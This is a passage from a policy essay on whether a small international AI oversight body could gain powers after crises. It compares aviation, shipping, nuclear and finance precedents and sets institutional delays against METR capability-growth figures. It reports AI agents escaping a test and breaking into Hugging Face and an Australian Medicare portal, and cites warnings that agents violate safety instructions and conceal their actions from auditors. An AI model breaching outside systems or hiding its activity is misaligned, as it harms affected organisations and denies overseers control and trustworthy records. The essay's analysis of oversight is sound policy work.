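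Companies could admit outside evaluators before any treaty required it. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, welcomes calls from AI companies to embed such evaluators. Under its conditions, evaluators would keep full editorial control, disclose their methods and access, and take no payment that depends on their findings. The international body could adopt these conditions as a standard and approve evaluators who met them. It would then have tested procedures ready when members voted on compulsory visits.

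### Where AI differs from the precedents

As with AI, private companies run most airlines and ships, but governments license aircraft and register ships, so ICAO and the IMO could work through existing national authorities. Many countries have no comparable authority for AI. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, companies control most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail, and governments lack the computing power, expertise and legal authority to evaluate the systems independently. In 2023 Britain gave its AI institute £100 million over two years, while large cloud companies were expected to invest $527 billion worldwide in 2026.

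A government's incident report may contain only what a company chose to tell it. To prevent this, the founding treaty could require members to pass laws that compel companies to report incidents and protect employees who report them directly to the secretariat. These duties would make ratification harder, but without them the body could not tell whether a year with few reports had few incidents.

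AI work also leaves fewer physical traces than nuclear work, where swipe samples exposed North Korea's false declaration. Anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them without removing or altering the original, so auditors cannot look for missing material the way nuclear inspectors do. The records of what an AI system did are mostly computer files, which someone can delete or change.

Large data centres are easier to find, because they occupy buildings and use a lot of electricity. An inspection could show how many chips a data centre had, but not necessarily what they had been used for. Chips that report on their own use might help, though Wilkinson and colleagues say such technology does not yet exist at scale. Until it does, they suggest monitoring AI systems through the services companies offer the public. This would miss systems that companies use only internally.

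AI systems may also mislead the people checking them, a problem that nuclear and aviation inspectors have had with people but not with equipment. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) warns that current training methods can lead AI agents to knowingly violate safety instructions and conceal their actions. Auditors would therefore need records that the agents could not alter.

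How well inspections work will probably depend on how many sites there are to inspect. Only a few companies can train the most advanced models, and they need enormous data centres, so auditors could work from a list, as chemical weapons inspectors do. Once a model's weights are public, far more people can run it, and inspectors would face something more like the problem the United States raised about biological weapons, that there were too many relevant sites to visit. On-site audits would therefore be much better suited to checking how companies develop new models than how people use copies already in circulation.

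## Would a small AI body gain powers in time?

The case for founding a small international AI body and letting it grow rests on four premises:

1. Governments can agree on a modest body now.
2. AI will cause crises that people notice and survive.
3. Governments will respond by strengthening the body that already exists.
4. They will do so soon enough to matter.

The plan works only if all four premises are true. Suppose, for illustration, that each has an 80 percent chance of being true, given that the ones before it are. The chance that all four are true is then about 41 percent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), so someone can find every premise likely and still doubt the plan.

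### Agreeing on a modest body now

Governments have already agreed on one modest body, the UN's scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly created without a vote. A new agency might not need every country's support. Chesterman and Hall (2026) argue in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* that a coalition of committed states, scientists and companies could start one and build its legitimacy over time.

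The main objection is that a body weak enough for everyone to accept may stay weak. *Going Nuclear?*, by Backovsky and Bryson, describes the Global Partnership on AI, which France and Canada proposed in 2017 and governments launched in 2020. The first Trump administration insisted on terms of reference that kept it from developing norms or policy. For at least three years, its steering committee took this to mean that its experts could not even study how to govern AI. The experts had to choose their own projects and had little contact with the governments they were meant to advise. Bryson was one of the experts, so the account is first-hand but may reflect personal frustration.

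The IMO also began as a purely advisory body but later gained power over safety and pollution, though never over the commercial questions its members had ruled out. Two cases are not much evidence, but they suggest founders can add powers later more easily than they can reopen an excluded subject.

### Crises that people notice and survive

Events in 2026 support this premise. In July, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. OpenAI's agents had also been involved in an incident at the software service RubyGems in May. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models had reached outside systems during similar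 tests.

In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". An AI failure can therefore alarm a government without causing a catastrophe.

However, the Australian government learned of the June breach only in September. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that agents may get better at hiding their activity, which would make later failures harder to notice. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

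The first crisis could also be a large one. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Brundage compares AI with "breakout time" in nuclear policy, which is how long a country would need to build a weapon after deciding to. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep that time at about a year so that other governments could react. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes in AI might take hours or even seconds, though others could take months. If a change takes only hours, governments may get no useful warning before the harm occurs.

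### Strengthening the body that already exists

Wilkinson and colleagues make the best case for this premise. They argue that crises speed up the use of existing mandates and forums but rarely create new ones. In 2008, for example, governments mostly gave more power to central banks, finance ministries and the G20.

Wilkinson and colleagues' own study includes a counterexample, though. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and disrupted British hospitals. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but the study found that the attack led to very little international governance, because no institution had jurisdiction or a procedure ready. This supports having a body in place before a crisis, but it also shows that governments can respond to a worldwide failure by strengthening their own agencies.

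The 2026 incidents have so far had a similar result:

- **United Nations.** The scientific panel published a brief on the Hugging Face break-in on 21 September. Two days later the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.
- **European Union.** The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters relayed. Its powers to evaluate AI models and fine their providers took effect in August, under a law finalised in 2024.
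- **United States.** Six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). These are voluntary commitments, and it is unclear how far the incidents prompted them. California sued OpenAI over the break-in. Congress had three major proposals to regulate advanced AI by early December but had passed none of them, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).
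- **Britain.** The government proposed the Manchester Compact, which the G20 has yet to discuss.

At the Security Council meeting, France called for a global mechanism to govern AI. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, said rapid progress was no reason to pause, and Russia wanted each state to decide its own controls, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) describes the American position as a rejection of international controls. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that on 24 November Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking governments to work towards a framework with "credible and independent oversight".

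No international body appears to have gained a new power over AI developers. The UN panel used its existing right to issue briefs, and did so within about two months. The Commission could consider investigations because legislators had given it powers two years earlier, although some lawyers argue that the law doesn't cover the tests because it exempts research. Both examples suggest that powers a body already has are more useful in a crisis than powers it might gain afterwards.

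This is not yet a fair test of the premise, because less than five months have passed since the break-in and the known damage was limited. Five months after Iraq's ceasefire terms, the IAEA's members had not agreed to any reform either. But five months after 11 September 2001, ICAO had amended its security rules and a ministerial conference was about to endorse compulsory audits. The response to the 2026 incidents has been much slower than ICAO's, and the United States opposes international controls. US opposition was a bad sign for earlier reforms.

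### Comparing the delays with AI progress

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has the best-known measure of how fast AI capabilities grow. It gives models tasks that people have completed and rates each task by how long it took the people. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half of the time.

In METR's original data, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Growth has since sped up. METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months. The table uses four months, so the number of doublings is the delay in months divided by four.

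| Crisis and new power | Time to new power | Doublings | Time to wide application | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 September 2001: first ICAO security audit | 14 months | 3.5 | About 6 years (181 states audited) | 18 |
| 11 September 2001: IMO security code adopted | 15 months | 4 | 2 years 11 months (almost 90% of declared ports had plans) | 9 |
| 2008 financial crisis: IMF makes assessments compulsory | 2 years | 6 | About 5 years (24 of the first 25 assessed or soon to be) | 15 |
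| SARS alert, March 2003: WHO regulations adopted | 2 years 2 months | 6.5 | 4 years 3 months (in force) | 13 |
| Iraq, Resolution 687, April 1991: Additional Protocol approved | 6 years 1 month | 18 | About 18 years (90 states had concluded one) | 54 |
| Torrey Canyon, March 1967: MARPOL adopted | 6 years 8 months | 20 | 16 years 7 months (in force) | 50 |
| Avianca crash, January 1990: compulsory ICAO safety audits begin | 9 years | 27 | 21 years (deadline for a full round of expanded audits) | 63 |

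Governments agreed on the Chernobyl conventions faster than on any of these, but the conventions did not let the IAEA check anything. The last figure for ICAO's safety audits overstates the delay, because narrower audits had begun in 1999.

Suppose that when a crisis happens, the best AI model can do a task that takes a person one working week. If the length of task it can do doubles every four months, it would double 3.5 times in the 14 months before the first audit, and the best model could then do a task of about 11 weeks (2^3.5). With a doubling time of seven months, it could do a task of only 4 weeks, and with 89 days, about 28 weeks.

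If task length doubled every four months, it would double just over 18 times in the Additional Protocol's 73 months, growing by a factor of about 300,000. One week of work would become roughly 6,000 years. That is not a believable forecast, and nobody knows whether the trend will last that long. Even at the slower rate of one doubling every seven months, task length would grow about 1,400-fold.

Longer tasks also do not translate directly into greater danger. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that a tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so equal numbers of doublings do not always mean equal progress. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation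 of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

The measure also works best for tasks that a computer can check. METR added tasks that need more judgement to its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America.

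Even with these caveats, a delay of six years looks far too long, though 14 months might be acceptable for some powers. A list of required safety tests could be out of date by the time inspectors used it, but a duty to report incidents or a right to see a company's records would apply to whatever models existed by then.

An AI body could also achieve wide coverage sooner, because only a few countries host the leading developers. The IMF's first compulsory assessments likewise needed to cover only a short list of financial centres. But having so few countries to cover helps only if the United States and China take part.

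If the Hugging Face break-in leads to stronger powers, a 14-month delay would end in September 2027, when the UN panel may come up for review. At the pace of the Additional Protocol, governments would agree on new powers in August 2032.

### Rival strategies

#### A strong agreement from the outset

A body with strong powers from the start would avoid the delay. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) discusses proposals to confine research on the most advanced AI to one joint international laboratory and ban it elsewhere. Inspectors would have to check that nobody was breaking the ban.

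The nuclear precedent is discouraging. An American plan for strict international control of atomic energy failed after 1946 because of Soviet opposition, and governments did not found the IAEA until 1957. Wasil notes that the IAEA's founding depended on broad agreement about the danger, which atomic weapons had made obvious in 1945. Experts still disagree, however, about when and how AI might threaten international security.

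Strong inspection powers do not guarantee enforcement. The OPCW can launch a chemical weapons inspection at 12 hours' notice. It suspended some of Syria's membership rights in 2021, but Wasil reports that Russia blocked tougher measures in the Security Council. Wasil still considers such agreements worthwhile, because they can buy time for safety research even if they eventually break down.

#### A new agency before any crisis

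Chesterman and Hall want governments to start building an International Artificial Intelligence Agency now. They warn that if the world waits for a crisis before building serious institutions, "we will already have failed." The agency would collect evidence, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, help governments build expertise, and give them a trusted place to share information about serious risks, but it would not license every model.

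This agency would also be modest, but its founders would not count on a disaster to make it useful. Chesterman and Hall think countries such as Britain, France, India, Japan and Singapore could start it without the United States and China, which they consider indispensable only in the long run. Until those two joined, the agency would depend on what American and Chinese companies chose to disclose. It would probably be better at setting standards and training regulators than at checking the most advanced models.

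#### Agreements among a few states

A small group that included the United States would have more leverage. Wasil describes a proposal called Chips for Peace, under which the United States and its allies would regulate their own advanced AI, share its benefits and control exports. Fewer governments would have to agree, and access to chips and AI services would give other countries a reason to join.

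Such a group would leave out China, at least at first. It could also repeat a problem that Wilkinson and colleagues identify in the response to the 2008 crisis, when institutions dominated by rich countries wrote many of the new rules and poorer countries had little say. Countries that had rules imposed on them might be slow to report incidents or admit inspectors.

#### Is the nuclear analogy misleading?

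Some critics think the IAEA is the wrong model for governing AI because AI could cause harm in less predictable ways than nuclear technology, and software spreads more easily than nuclear material. Backovsky and Bryson, who summarise these arguments, reply that AI still needs chips, buildings and electricity, and that American export controls on advanced chips already resemble controls on nuclear equipment. But they agree with the critics that AI governance cannot wait as long as nuclear governance did.

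Brundage thinks computing supply chains are easier to monitor than nuclear ones, since they depend heavily on single companies such as the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and ASML, a Dutch supplier of chipmaking machines. But Brundage expects inspectors to have much more trouble tracking the thousand largest data centres than the ten largest. They might also fail to notice that a company had switched off an important safety feature.

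### False assurance and excessive powers

A weak body could do harm if governments assumed they were protected just because it existed, much as the IAEA's members trusted safeguards that missed Iraq's weapons programme. An AI body that approved a company's paperwork could create similar confidence in models it had never examined.

The body could reduce this risk by publishing what it could not check alongside its findings. The UN panel's brief suggests that a body with few powers does not have to offer reassurance. In it, the panel warned that stopping the Hugging Face incident did not guarantee that humans would keep control of more capable agents. But the panel does not certify anyone, and a body that did would face more pressure from companies and their governments to give good news.

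The opposite worry is that governments frightened by a crisis would give an AI body too much power. Emergency controls on AI could let officials demand private data or shut down services their critics use, just as some governments used Resolution 1373 against domestic opponents.

Defining emergency powers in advance, as Wilkinson and colleagues propose, would reduce this risk, and so would time limits and court review. These safeguards would be easier to enforce within a country than internationally, where few organizations answer to a court. That is a good reason to let an international body investigate and warn but leave the power to shut down AI systems with national governments. However, a government might refuse to act against one of its own companies.
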